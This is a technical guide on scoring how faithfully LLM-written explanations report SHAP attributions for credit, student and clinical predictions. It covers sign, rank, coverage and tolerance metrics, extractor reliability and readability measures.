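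The scorer should look for claims that a feature influenced the prediction, because mentioning a feature is not in itself an error. The researchers told the writers that the prediction models had not used protected attributes such as sex and race. In three of the four datasets, 45 of the 46 mentions of such attributes correctly stated that the model had not used them. In the fourth dataset, which was about students, GPT-4o mini told some of them that their poor health could significantly affect their performance at school. A search for the word "health" would catch both the false claims and the true disclaimers.

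*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) applies three checks to texts about credit risk. Every feature in the text must be among those supplied to the writer, every stated direction must match its attribution, and the text must mention the feature with the largest attribution. One example fails all three. An applicant with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000, and the model predicted a 94% probability of default. The text listed the applicant's age, income, home ownership and plan to use the loan for a business venture as reasons for the high risk. In the attributions, only home ownership had raised the risk, and the other three had lowered it. The text didn't mention the size of the loan, which had by far the largest attribution.

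Sign agreement for this text is 1 of 4 if the scorer counts age and 1 of 3 if not, since age was in the applicant's profile but not among the four features supplied as reasons. A small language model from 2023 wrote the text, and Pratama and Tseng say that one case cannot establish a failure rate. The case does show that a careful prompt is not enough to ensure sign agreement, because theirs had marked each feature as increasing or decreasing the risk. They recommend running the checks on every text and replacing any that fails with a fixed template.

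### How reliable the extractor is

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested their extractor, GPT-4o, in two ways.

They first produced 60 texts with known faults by shuffling the attributions among the four features before giving the table to the writer. The method flagged all 60 for a wrong direction or a wrong order. This was a fairly easy test, because any real shuffle puts at least two features in the wrong place, which gave the extractor two or more chances to catch each text. The extractor might do worse on a text like C, which has a single reversed direction. Even with all 60 caught, the true miss rate could be as high as about 5%.

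The second test looked for false alarms in 60 human-written texts. The method flagged eight. On inspection, seven contained real mistakes or wording too ambiguous to settle, and one was correct. The researchers assumed that the 52 unflagged texts were also correct because the first test had found no misses. That gives one false alarm in 53 correct texts.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* later tested a newer extractor on a larger sample, checking its records by hand against 100 texts. The records were fully correct for 94. Three of the six errors were in values and only one was in a direction, out of roughly 300 directions in the sample. That accuracy is excellent for comparing systems, though a strict pass requirement would still reject a few correct texts. The paper used an extractor from a company that had made none of the models that wrote the texts, to avoid bias, because language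 models tend to favour text from their own family.

He and Martens tried to reduce extraction errors by having five language models read each text and take a majority vote. This helped most of their systems but made some worse, because weaker extractors could outvote the best one. They reviewed 18 texts where the vote was still wrong, and all five extractors had failed on four of them. The main difficulty was vague wording, especially about importance. Adding extractors doesn't make it clearer which effect is larger when a text calls one "slight" and the next "minor".

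He and Martens did not look for errors the extractor had missed. There were too many unflagged texts to read, so they relied on the earlier result of 60 out of 60. A lender that uses this method should have someone read a sample of the texts that pass as well as those that fail, because otherwise it would never find out about the misses.

### When the table contradicts common sense

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also tested what writers do with a table that makes no sense. They took the four largest attributions in each case, reversed the order of the features, and gave each feature the opposite sign. The values and descriptions stayed the same. Applied to the loan table, the procedure would produce this:

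| Feature | Original attribution | Inverted attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.18 | −0.06 |
| Debt | +0.11 | −0.07 |
| Savings | −0.07 | +0.11 |
| Time in current job | +0.06 | −0.18 |

A faithful writer would report that the missed payments had lowered the risk and the savings had raised it. Its text would disagree with the original table on every direction, giving a sign agreement of 0. Writers occasionally get a sign wrong, which here would restore the original sign, so the researchers expected about 0.04.

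The actual figures were between 0.15 and 0.31. Mistral Large restored the fewest signs, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 restored about twice as many. The same texts reproduced around 98% of the values and nearly always followed the false order. The models could evidently copy the table, but they often did not write that scoring goals had hurt a football team's chances of an award.

The errors also tended to agree with common sense. In the student cases, the writers most often changed the sign for the number of classes a student had failed in the past. In the inverted tables, past failures improved the student's chances, which is hard to explain. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues hypothesize that a language model relies on its general knowledge over a table that contradicts it. The extractor, also a language model, could have contributed by reading the sensible direction into a text that gave the false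 one. The validation tests can't rule this out, because they checked only whether a text had any error at all.

Real tables produce the same behaviour. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* used unaltered SHAP tables for four datasets about credit, employment and education, and the averages differed greatly between writers:

| Writer | Sign agreement | Value agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 98.9% |
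| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 95.5% |

The smaller models were much worse at directions than at values. Of all the sign errors, 86% presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. In the German credit data, having no checking account, having no known savings and having a "critical" credit history all counted in the applicant's favour, though they sound bad. GPT-4o mini never described these features correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time, which was still less often than for ordinary features.

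Common sense explains only some of these errors. Every person in the study had received an unfavourable decision, and the writers had to explain it. In a third of the student cases, all three of the largest attributions pointed towards passing. These students received an unfavourable decision only because the researchers had assigned remedial classes to anyone whose predicted chance of failing was above 10%. Two of the language models then described favourable features as problems. One text referred to "challenges in the past" for students who had never failed a class. Pratama and Tseng's loan text may be another example, because most people would expect a high income to lower the risk, but the writer used it to justify a high-risk rating.

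Writers are much more likely to reverse a true but surprising attribution than the average error rate suggests. The writers tested by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues got 1% to 4% of directions wrong on ordinary tables and 15% to 31% wrong on inverted ones. If one feature in 25 is surprising and the writer reverses only that one, sign agreement is still 0.96. A developer who sees that average may conclude that the texts are sound, even though they are wrong in every case where the model behaves oddly.

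These errors can also affect some groups more than others. In data on Saudi employees, one to five years of experience counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Women were about twice as likely as men to have that much experience, so the model got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Changing only a protected attribute in the prompt hardly changed these errors, so the model was not treating women differently as such.

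To test for the problem, a designer can have someone mark the surprising rows in a set of tables before reading any texts, then calculate sign agreement for those rows alone. If the real tables contain too few surprising rows, the designer can use inverted ones. When most of the listed features favoured the applicant, it also helps if the prompt includes the decision threshold and lets the writer say that the listed features do not account for the decision.

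### Reasons the table cannot check

A writer might expand the sentence about debt in text A to this: "Your debts come to 48% of your income, which raised the risk because people with high debts have less money for unexpected costs." The table shows the 48% and the direction of its effect, but it doesn't support the part after "because", which is a claim about borrowers in general. A text about a student has the same problem if it attributes an unfavorable prediction to many absences "because they show low engagement".

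Writers often add such reasons because designers ask for them. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues told their writers to suggest briefly why each feature could have had its effect. They call these additions assumptions and score them under plausibility, separately from faithfulness. Separate scoring is sensible because an added reason can be true of the world but unrelated to the model. It can even make a false statement more convincing. For example, GPT-4o mini reversed the effect of work experience and gave the reasonable-sounding explanation that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment".

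Recent studies treat additions differently. Feustel and colleagues told their raters to count any information missing from the supplied context as incorrect, however plausible it was. Under that rule, the longer sentence about debt is an error. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) instructs its LLM judge to check names, values and relationships against the provided information only, but the instructions don't cover statements that the information neither supports nor contradicts. One judge might mark the sentence about debt as wrong, while another might ignore everything after "because".

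Background claims are easier to check in medicine, where many have a written source. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) scores grounding in clinical guidelines as a separate measure. Across 14 explanations of predicted deaths in intensive care, grounding averaged only 0.143 out of 1, while plausibility averaged 0.671. The explanations scored 92.9% for "direction consistency", but this measured agreement with the predicted level of risk, whereas sign agreement checks each feature. Their overlap with the most important SHAP features was only 0.171, so they could match the predicted level of risk while giving mostly other reasons for it.

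Another approach is to give the writer background documents. *NEURON* (2026) describes a clinical system that retrieves such documents, so a scorer can check the writer's reasons against them. The system's texts covered 94% of the total size of the attributions, but this measures only coverage of the attribution table, and a text could score as high while misusing its documents. A scorer would need to count separately how many of the added reasons follow from a retrieved passage.

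For the loan texts, a third verdict next to "match" and "mismatch" would be enough. The sentences below are invented additions to text A.

| Added sentence | What the scorer finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Your 20 years in your job lowered the risk." | The table has 1 year and +0.06 | Mismatch; fail |
| "Renting your home raised the risk." | The model has no such feature | Invented feature; fail |
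| "People with high debts have less money for unexpected costs." | Nothing in the table bears on it | Cannot check; count separately |

The scorer should check the table and the applicant's file before using the third verdict. For example, the student's record contradicts the remark about past "challenges", even though the remark sounds like background. The lender should decide how to handle any remaining reasons. The safest choice is to tell the writer not to add reasons. If the lender thinks added reasons help applicants, it can supply a short list of approved explanations for each feature and have the scorer fail any others. In either case, the text shouldn't present a general fact about borrowers as the model's reasoning.

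### Perplexity as a test of added reasons

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues hoped to score added reasons automatically with perplexity. A language model reads a sentence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. If the *N* tokens have probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>N</sub>*, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

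For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the perplexity is about 4.6. This means that the language model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between 4.6 equally likely tokens. An unreasonable claim should contain tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and so have a higher perplexity. With a small version of Llama 3, "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

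The idea worked in the first test. The researchers took 50 reasons from various texts, set aside three that turned out to be statements about the data, and rewrote the other 47 by hand to make them less reasonable. Perplexity rose for 42 of them and fell only slightly for the other five. The largest fall was for a sentence about students' social lives, which could arguably raise or lower grades.

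The second test used the texts from the inverted tables. Their writers had to explain why past failures would help a student or why goals would hurt a team, so the perplexity of their reasons should have risen. It fell for two of the four writers and did not change consistently for the other two. The researchers extracted each reason and measured it alone, so the surrounding paragraphs did not cause this result.

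The results differed because the sentences were produced differently. In the first test, the sentences in each pair were nearly identical apart from the claim, so a change in perplexity mostly reflected the claim. In the second, the writer composed a new sentence and phrased an odd effect as naturally as it could. Perplexity also depends on spelling and on how common the phrasing is, and between two unrelated sentences these can outweigh any difference in how much sense they make. Some of the reasons weren't odd, because the writer had already restored the sensible direction. He and Martens tried the measure again in a pilot experiment, found only negligible differences that they could not interpret, and dropped it.

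Even with a more sensitive version, a rubric that rewards low perplexity would favor what people usually write. An accurate account of a surprising attribution has to contain an unusual sentence, such as "your lack of a checking account lowered the risk", and would score worse than a false but conventional one.

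## Are the most important reasons given as the most important?

Text B gets every value and direction right, but it presents debt to the applicant as the main reason for the high estimate. In the attribution table, missed payments raised the risk by 0.18 and debt by only 0.11. To catch errors like this, a rubric needs separate scores for whether the text names the largest features, puts them in the right order, and gives a fair idea of how far apart they are, because a text can do well on one and badly on another.

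### Measures borrowed from comparisons of attribution methods

The usual measures come from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). In interviews, the researchers asked 25 data scientists who used SHAP and similar methods what counts as a disagreement between two explanations of the same prediction. Twenty-one mentioned different top features, 19 mentioned opposite directions of effect, and 18 mentioned a different order among the top features. Sixteen said they also compared particular pairs, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. The researchers turned these answers into formulas, and Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues adapted some of the formulas to compare a text with its attribution table.

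The formulas ignore the size of attribution values and use only which features appear, their signs and their ranks, because nearly all the data scientists said that values from different methods are not comparable. A written explanation is based on a single attribution table, so a rubric can also use the sizes to judge whether an ordering error is large or trivial. The interviews show what professionals notice when they compare two charts, which may not be what misleads a loan applicant.

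### Naming the largest features

Top-*k* overlap is the share of the table's *k* largest features that are also among the *k* features the text presents as most important:

$$O_k = \frac{|T_k \cap T_k^*|}{k}$$

Here *T<sub>k</sub>* is the text's top *k* features, and the starred version is the table's top *k* by absolute size. All four loan texts have an *O*<sub>4</sub> of 1.00. For text B, *O*<sub>2</sub> is also 1.00 because its top two features are the right ones, but *O*<sub>1</sub> is 0. *O*<sub>1</sub> is therefore a simple test of whether the text gives the right main reason. It is stricter than the check Pratama and Tseng recommend, which requires only that the text mention the feature with the largest attribution.

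Top-*k* overlap treats all *k* features alike. Coverage takes their size into account by measuring how much of the total absolute attribution belongs to the features in the text:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\sum_{j \in M} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in F} |\phi_j|}$$

*M* is the set of features in the text, and *F* is the set of all features in the table. The absolute attributions in the loan table add up to 0.46.

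| Features in the text | Sum of absolute attributions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.18 | 39% |
| The above and debt | 0.29 | 63% |
| The above and savings | 0.36 | 78% |
| The above and time in current job | 0.42 | 91% |
| All five | 0.46 | 100% |

The formula uses absolute values so that positive and negative attributions don't cancel out. Missed payments and debt together raised the risk by 0.29, which is 91% of the 0.32 difference between the baseline and the prediction. If the explanation also mentioned savings, which lowered the risk, the signed share would fall to 69% even though the explanation would be more complete.

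Coverage also helps determine how many features a text needs. Four are enough for the loan table, but in a table of 20 features with equal attributions, four would cover only 20%. A designer who wants short texts can set a minimum coverage, such as 80%, and let the number of features vary.

The clinical system *NEURON* explains predictions of whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. Its reported coverage of 94% uses a version of this measure called SHAP-mass coverage, and is an average over 30 runs with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points. The denominator includes only top-ranked features with an absolute attribution of at least 0.01, and it excludes embeddings, which are strings of numbers that represent medical concepts and that readers can't interpret. A text could therefore score 100% without accounting for everything that influenced the prediction.

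The system's design also made a high score likely. Code listed the main features and their effects, and the prompt marked the ones the language model had to cover. The result shows that the language model mostly included the features the prompt required. A language model that had to choose the features itself might do much worse.

Coverage doesn't measure whether the text describes the features correctly. Text C has the same 91% coverage as text A, even though it reverses the effect of savings.

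### Putting them in order

Rank agreement is the share of stated features whose implied place in the order of importance matches the table. If *R* is the set of features with a place in the text's order, *r<sub>j</sub>* the place of feature *j* in the text, and the starred version its place in the table, then

$$\text{RA} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R}\,[r_j = r_j^*]$$

Text B ranks savings third and time in the job fourth, as in the table, but puts debt and missed payments in the wrong places. Its rank agreement is 2 of 4, or 0.50.

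One swap puts two of a text's four features out of place, which removes half of its rank agreement score. This makes writers look worse at ordering features than they are. The 100 texts that He and Martens started from had a rank agreement of 0.900 and a sign agreement of 0.958. Across 400 features, that is 40 rank errors and about 17 sign errors. A feature can't be out of place alone, so the 40 rank errors came from at most 20 texts.

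The order of reasons still seems harder for writers to get right than their direction. With the detailed prompt, the language models that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested averaged from about 0.82 (Llama 3) to above 0.90 (GPT-4o) on rank agreement, and at least 0.96 on sign agreement. People scored 0.94 to 0.97 on rank agreement. With the minimal prompt, which didn't ask for the order of importance, the language models' rank agreement fell to between 0.64 and 0.80.

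Kendall's tau looks at pairs of features instead of places. If *C* is the number of pairs that the text and the table put in the same order, *D* the number they put in opposite orders, and *n* the number of features, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The result runs from 1, for the same order throughout, to −1 for a complete reversal. Four features make six pairs. Text B has five in the right order and one in the wrong order, so its tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. (Krishna and colleagues use the plain share of pairs in the same order, here 5 of 6. Without ties, tau is twice that share minus 1.)

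| Order of importance in the text | Rank agreement | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Payments, debt, savings, job (text A) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Debt, payments, savings, job (text B) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Debt, savings, job, payments | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Job, savings, debt, payments | 0.00 | −1.00 |

Rank agreement gives the orders in the third and fourth rows the same score, though the third has only one feature out of sequence and the fourth is completely reversed. The problem gets worse as the list gets longer. If a text about eight features puts the second-ranked feature last and is otherwise correct, its rank agreement is 0.13 and its tau is 0.57.

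This may explain part of a result from He and Martens. When they increased the number of features per text from four to eight, the rank agreement of the unrevised texts fell from 0.85–0.91 to 0.66–0.78, depending on which language model extracted the ranks. Sign agreement stayed at about 0.95. They attribute the decline to longer texts being harder to write and read, which is probably right, but the same mistake also lowers rank agreement more in a longer list.

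Tau can be high even when a text omits the main reason, because it compares only the features in the text. Suppose a text leaves out the missed payments, which are the main reason, and gives debt, savings, time in the job and age of the oldest account, in that order. Every pair is in the right order, so tau is 1.00. Rank agreement is 0, because each feature is one place too high. A designer who uses tau should therefore always report it with top-*k* overlap or coverage, which are 0.75 and 61% for this text.

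### Near ties

Suppose a writer swaps the last two features in text A, so that time in the job raised the risk "somewhat" and savings lowered it "by slightly less". Rank agreement is 0.50 and tau is 0.67, the same as for text B, even though the swapped features' attributions differ in size by only 0.01 here and by 0.07 in text B. Believing this text's error would do an applicant almost no harm.

A tolerance solves this. The scorer ignores any pair of features whose absolute attributions are closer than a set amount, here 0.02, and calculates tau from the remaining pairs:

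$$\tau_{0.02} = \frac{C' - D'}{C' + D'}$$

*C′* and *D′* count only the pairs at least 0.02 apart. In the loan texts, savings and time in the job are the only pair closer than that, which leaves five pairs. Text B has four right and one wrong, so its score is (4 − 1)/5, or 0.60. The text that swaps savings and time in the job has all five right and scores 1.00.

The same tolerance should apply to top-*k* overlap. If a text covers three features and names the time in the job instead of the savings, the strict *O*<sub>3</sub> is 0.67, but the two features are so close that either is a reasonable third choice. (The scoring program should round before it compares. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.06 minus 0.04 comes out slightly below 0.02, so the program would treat time in the job and age of the account as a near tie.)

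Another option is to weight each pair by the size of its gap, which follows a suggestion by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues to add weights to the basic measure. The six gaps in the loan texts add up to 0.40. Text B then scores (0.33 − 0.07)/0.40, or 0.65, and the near-tie swap scores (0.39 − 0.01)/0.40, or 0.95. Weighting avoids an arbitrary cutoff, so it is attractive for comparing systems. A tolerance is more practical for judging a single text because it shows clearly whether a particular sentence is wrong.

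### Setting the tolerance

The figure of 0.02 should be based partly on how the software calculates the attributions. Many programs estimate SHAP values from a random sample of feature subsets. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) shows that when they do, a second run of the same calculation can put different features at the top.

A lender can measure this sampling variation by repeating the calculation for the same applicant. Suppose each attribution has a standard deviation of 0.007 over 20 runs (an invented figure). If the errors are independent, the difference between two attributions has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.007, or about 0.01. A gap smaller than twice that, 0.02, could easily be due to sampling. If the true gap between savings and time in the job is 0.01, about one run in six will put them in the wrong order. That will practically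 never happen with missed payments and debt.

The lender could also use the average of the 20 runs as its table. The same calculation would then give a tolerance of about 0.004, and savings would reliably rank above time in the job. But the two would still differ by one percentage point of risk, which hardly justifies failing a text. The tolerance should be the larger of the sampling noise and the smallest difference that matters to the reader.

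Goldwasser and Hooker offer a more rigorous test. It corrects for the chance that the top feature ranks first partly by luck, which would make an ordinary comparison with the runner-up too optimistic. The test compares the top feature with every feature below it. If its attribution is clearly larger than all of theirs, the test moves to second place, and it continues until a feature fails the comparison. With the invented standard deviation of 0.007 and an error rate of 5%, the test would confirm missed payments as first and debt as second. It would stop at savings, whose lead over time in the job has a p-value of about 0.31. A rubric could then require the first two places and accept the next two in either order.

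The test assumes that the estimates are unbiased, roughly normally distributed and independent of one another. Some SHAP software uses the same samples for several features, so the estimates are not independent, but Goldwasser and Hooker found that the test remained valid in their experiments and was, if anything, somewhat conservative. They also give methods that keep sampling until the top ranks are secure. These work well for large gaps, but a gap half as large needs about four times as many samples, so allowing a tolerance for near ties takes much less computation.

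Repeated runs capture only one kind of instability. The version of SHAP for tree-based models doesn't need random sampling, so it returns the same numbers every time it runs on the same data. The lender then has to choose the tolerance in another way, such as by changing the inputs slightly. *NEURON* did this and compared the top features before and after. On average, 74.8% of the features on at least one list were on both. Two lists of seven features with six in common would have about the same overlap.

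They also compared sets of attributions from repeated runs using cosine similarity, which averaged 0.96 between the new runs and the original. As the researchers acknowledge, a few large attributions can dominate this measure, so it can stay high even when features with smaller attributions change rank. A designer who wants to know whether the order is stable would need to compare the orders directly. Even a stable order may depend on the choice of attribution method.

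### Largest effects or reasons for the outcome

The loan table ranks features by the absolute size of their attributions. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues do the same but describe it as a choice. The alternative is to rank only the features that pushed the prediction towards the outcome, here those that raised the estimated risk.

| Place | All features by absolute size | Only features that raised the risk |
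|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments (+0.18) | Missed payments (+0.18) |
| 2 | Debt (+0.11) | Debt (+0.11) |
| 3 | Savings (−0.07) | Time in current job (+0.06) |
| 4 | Time in current job (+0.06) | Age of oldest account (+0.04) |

The right ranking depends on the question. Ranking by absolute size answers "What influenced the estimate most?", and the applicant should be told that the savings helped. The directional ranking answers "Why is my risk so high?", where savings don't belong because they lowered the risk. A lender that has to list its reasons for a refusal, as some legal notices require, is closer to answering the second question.

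However, directional ranking can leave out the largest factors. In the student cases where the three largest attributions all pointed towards passing, a list of reasons for failing would include none of them. The reader would see only minor problems and no sign that the student's record was mostly favourable. A lender can avoid this by ranking the reasons for the outcome and then adding the largest factor against it, labelled as such.

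The writer and the scorer must use the same ranking. If the writer lists the four features in the right-hand column and the scorer checks them against the left-hand one, top-4 overlap is 0.75 and rank agreement is 0.50, even though the text meets the lender's request exactly. With directional ranking, the total in the coverage formula should also change to 0.39, the combined amount by which four features raised the risk. The first three account for 90% of that.

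### Order of mention and stated importance

All these scores depend on knowing how the text ranks the features by importance. The easy method is to take the features in the order they appear. This usually works, but He and Martens describe two cases where it doesn't.

In one text about a student, the four features appeared in the same order as in the attribution table. But the sentence about the last and least important, the number of past failures, began with "most critically". The language model that extracted the ranks put past failures second and the table's second feature fourth.

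| How the scorer reads the text | Place of past failures | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| By order of mention | 4 | 1.00 |
| As the extractor did | 2 | 0.50 |
| By the literal meaning of "most critically" | 1 | 0.00 |

The extractor correctly reported a rank error, since a reader could easily conclude that past failures mattered a great deal. But the revision system treated every rank error as a misplaced sentence. Its instructions to the writer were to move sentences that were already in the right place and change nothing else, so the misleading phrase remained in every later draft. This happened in only two of the 100 texts. A simple fix is to report the words that caused the error along with the ranks.

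The other case concerns a football team's chances of an award. The text described the team's failure to score as "the most influential factor", followed by possession, which had "slightly" improved the chances, attempts on goal, which had provided a "minor" boost, and fouls, which had hurt the chances. The features were in the right order, but readers can't tell from the wording whether "slightly" is more than "minor", or how large the effect of the fouls was. He and Martens call such texts "arguably" faithful. A different version of the system rewrote the text to describe possession as the "second most impactful" factor, attempts as the third most important and fouls as the fourth, and the extractor then read the order correctly.

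Extractors also disagree more about rank than about signs or values. When five language models each read the same 100 texts, their average rank agreement ranged from 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.95 to 0.96 for signs and about 0.99 for values. Low rank agreement may therefore mean that the writer got the order wrong or never clearly stated one.

Scoring the stated importance also leaves writers free to group factors by direction, as the coherence critic used by He and Martens advised. The harm from that critic's advice was mainly to rank. With Mistral Medium 3.1, rank agreement fell from 0.90 to 0.77, while sign agreement rose from 0.95 to 0.98. Grouping need not do this damage if the writer states the order in words. An invented version for the loan could read:

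> Your missed payments raised the risk most, followed by your debts and then your short time in the job. Your savings lowered it, by slightly more than your time in the job raised it.

Savings come last in this text, but a careful reader can work out that they had the third-largest effect. A hurried reader may miss this, so it is better to mention features in order of importance when the text reads well that way.

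### Anchors for order

The anchors below apply to stated importance and use the tolerance of 0.02. Words such as "main", "second" and "by slightly less" indicate an order of importance. The position of a reason in the text counts only if the reasons are explicitly listed in order of importance.

| Score | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The text makes the order clear for every pair at least 0.02 apart, and the order matches the table | Text A; text A with the near-tie swap |
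| 1 | Every order the text states for such pairs is correct, but it leaves at least one of them open | The football text, unless its last three features are near ties |
| 0 | The text ranks a feature above another whose attribution is at least 0.02 larger | Text B; the student text with "most critically" |

The football text states that the lack of goals mattered more than each of the other three features, which gives the order of three of the six pairs. The scorer should report "three of three stated pairs correct, three pairs not stated", as with missing feature values. If the scorer left out the unstated pairs without saying so, a writer could get a higher tau by being vague.

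A text that scores 0 should fail, because it would give the applicant a false idea of what mattered more. A score of 1 is a reason to send the text back and ask for words like "second" and "third". Tau is better used to compare systems, since no threshold has an obvious meaning for a single text. A tau of 0.60 could result from a wrong main reason, as in text B, or from a mistake further down the list.

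### How far apart the reasons are

A text can name the right features in the right order and still distort their importance. For example, an explanation for the loan might say, "Your missed payments were by far the main reason, and your debts played only a small part." For these two features, top-*k* overlap and tau are both 1.00. But debt accounts for about a quarter of the total attribution, and its effect was more than half that of the missed payments.

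Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues leave open whether a text should give the attributions or only their order. Text D gives the attributions, so a scorer can check the sizes exactly, though an applicant may not know what "a Shapley value of +0.18" means. Text A gives only the order of its first two reasons. A compromise is to say that the missed payments "added about 18 percentage points" and the debts "about 11". This works when the attributions are in the same units as the prediction, as they are here.

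If the lender prefers words, it should define them in advance. For this model, "slightly" could mean less than 0.05, "somewhat" 0.05 to 0.10, and "strongly" more than 0.10. A scorer can then check each word against the table. Comparisons need a rule too. For example, a text should call one reason "by far" the larger only if its attribution is at least twice the other's, and should not call two reasons "about equal" if one attribution is twice the other.

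Without the table, a scorer can easily mistake a correct size word for an error. One text that He and Martens quote says the most influential factor, the father's job, "slightly boosted" a student's chances. The coherence critic saw a contradiction and asked the writer to delete "slightly". But the largest of several small effects is still small, and if that was the case here, deleting the word made the text less accurate.

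## Can a non-expert follow the explanation?

Text D passes every check against the attribution table, but an applicant who has never heard of a Shapley value will learn little from it. A rubric for non-experts therefore also needs criteria for whether the reader can understand the explanation, which are harder to define than agreement with a table.

### Five qualities that are easy to confuse

The table below separates five qualities. Each example has one quality but lacks another. All are invented except the two that refer to the loan texts.

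| Quality | Meaning | Example that lacks it | What the example still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Each sentence is grammatical and sounds natural | "Three payment you missed, this raise risk the most." | Comprehension |
| Coherence | The sentences fit together without contradictions, false contrasts or gaps | "Your missed payments raised the risk. However, your debts raised it too." | Fluency |
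| Readability | The wording and sentences are easy to read | Text D | Coherence |
| Comprehension | The reader can correctly answer questions or make predictions afterwards | "Several facts about you affected the result. Some of them mattered a lot." | Readability |
| Plausibility | The explanation seems convincing | Text C's sentence about savings raising the risk | Readability |

A scorer can judge fluency, coherence and readability from the text alone. Comprehension and plausibility depend on the reader, so a scorer who hasn't asked readers can only guess at them.

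A comprehension test also needs an answer key, which can come from either the text or the attribution table. A reader of text B who names debt as the main reason has understood the text but is wrong about the attributions, so the answer earns a point only if the key comes from the text. Scoring against the text measures how clearly the writer wrote, while scoring against the table measures whether the reader ends up with a true belief about the attributions. The two keys agree if the designer tests only texts that have passed the faithfulness checks.

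### What a readability formula counts

The best-known readability formula is Flesch Reading Ease, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948. He fitted its weights to the results of reading tests for schoolchildren:

$$\text{RE} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Most texts score between 0 and 100 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, with higher scores meaning easier text. Ordinary plain English scores between 60 and 70. The score depends only on sentence length and word length, and longer sentences and words lower it.

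Applying the formula to the loan texts requires first deciding how many syllables "62%" has. A program might count each figure as one syllable, or count the syllables a person would say when reading it aloud ("sixty-two percent", five syllables).

| | Text A | Text D |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 3 | 3 |
| Words | 65 | 59 |
| Syllables, each figure as one | 84 | 95 |
| Reading Ease | 75.5 | 50.7 |
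| Syllables, figures read aloud | 97 | 134 |
| Reading Ease | 58.6 | −5.3 |

Text A correctly scores as easier under both rules. But text D's score drops from fairly difficult to below the bottom of the scale when the rule changes, even though the text is the same. A lender that sets a minimum score therefore has to specify the counting rule first, and scores from different programs may not be comparable.

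The formula also doesn't measure whether the reader knows a word. Suppose a text for the loan applicant said, "Your DTI is high. It raised your risk." These sentences score 97, which counts as very easy, even with DTI (debt-to-income ratio) counted as three syllables. An applicant could understand "Your debts are high compared with your income, and this raised your risk," but the formula rates this version as slightly harder, at 96, because the sentence is longer.

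Word order doesn't affect the score either. Text B has the same words as text A, so both score 75.5, and shuffling either into nonsense wouldn't change that. Text C makes a false statement about savings but scores higher, at 79.4, because "raised" is shorter than "lowered" and a few other words differ.

Automatic readability scores made more sense for earlier systems. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (Atanasova, 2022) describes a program that explained fact-checking verdicts by combining sentences from a longer article. Such sentences often don't fit together, so a second program reordered them, inserted and deleted phrases, and paraphrased. The thesis reports automatic readability results for the edited explanations and, separately, human judgments of their quality. A change in sentence length can be informative when text is assembled this way. Current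 language models almost always write smooth sentences, so an applicant is more likely to have trouble with an unknown term or an unclear comparison.

Other automatic measures of "readability" measure something different. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, studied patterns that a language model has learned, such as a group of words about computer networks. They define readability as how well people can comprehend such a pattern, and estimate it by coherence, which is how similar in meaning the words in the group are. This one measure covers three of the five qualities in the table. It suits their purpose because it agreed closely with human ratings and can draw on more than 2,000 samples per pattern, while a human rater sees fewer than 20. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss some of what makes an explanation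 readable. A loan text could easily score well on such a measure because words like "delinquency", "default" and "liquid assets" are similar in meaning, even if its reader couldn't understand it.

A rubric designer can use a readability formula to flag explanations for a person to review, such as any that score below 50. The score shouldn't count towards the rubric total, because a writer could raise the score by splitting sentences and abbreviating terms.

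### Anchors that a scorer can observe

Most scorers would find it easier to judge coherence and readability by looking for particular faults than by rating the text as a whole. Four checks cover the faults that have come up most often in these explanations.

| Check | What counts as a fault |
|---|---|
| Terms | A technical term or abbreviation that the text doesn't explain where it first appears |
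| Contrast | A word such as "but" or "however" between two effects in the same direction |
| Size | "Slightly" or a similar word for the main factor, with no remark that all the effects were small |
| Outcome | No statement of what the model predicted for this person |

The check on terms needs a list of technical words, because lenders and applicants disagree about which words are technical. The lender could ask a few customers to mark the words they don't know in a sample of texts, then forbid those words or require an explanation of them. Text D would probably fail on "payment delinquencies", "Shapley value", "liquid assets" and "employment tenure".

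The contrast check comes from a real example in He and Martens. The text first describes how a student's five past failures reduced the chance of passing. The next sentence begins with "However" and turns to the student's weekend drinking, which also reduced it. "However" leads the reader to expect good news, so they may misread the sentence. The scorer should apply this check only when the contrast word links two effects. In another of their examples, a patient's age of 29 was below average but "still" slightly increased the risk. Here "still" helps the reader by contrasting what the table showed with what one would expect of a young patient.

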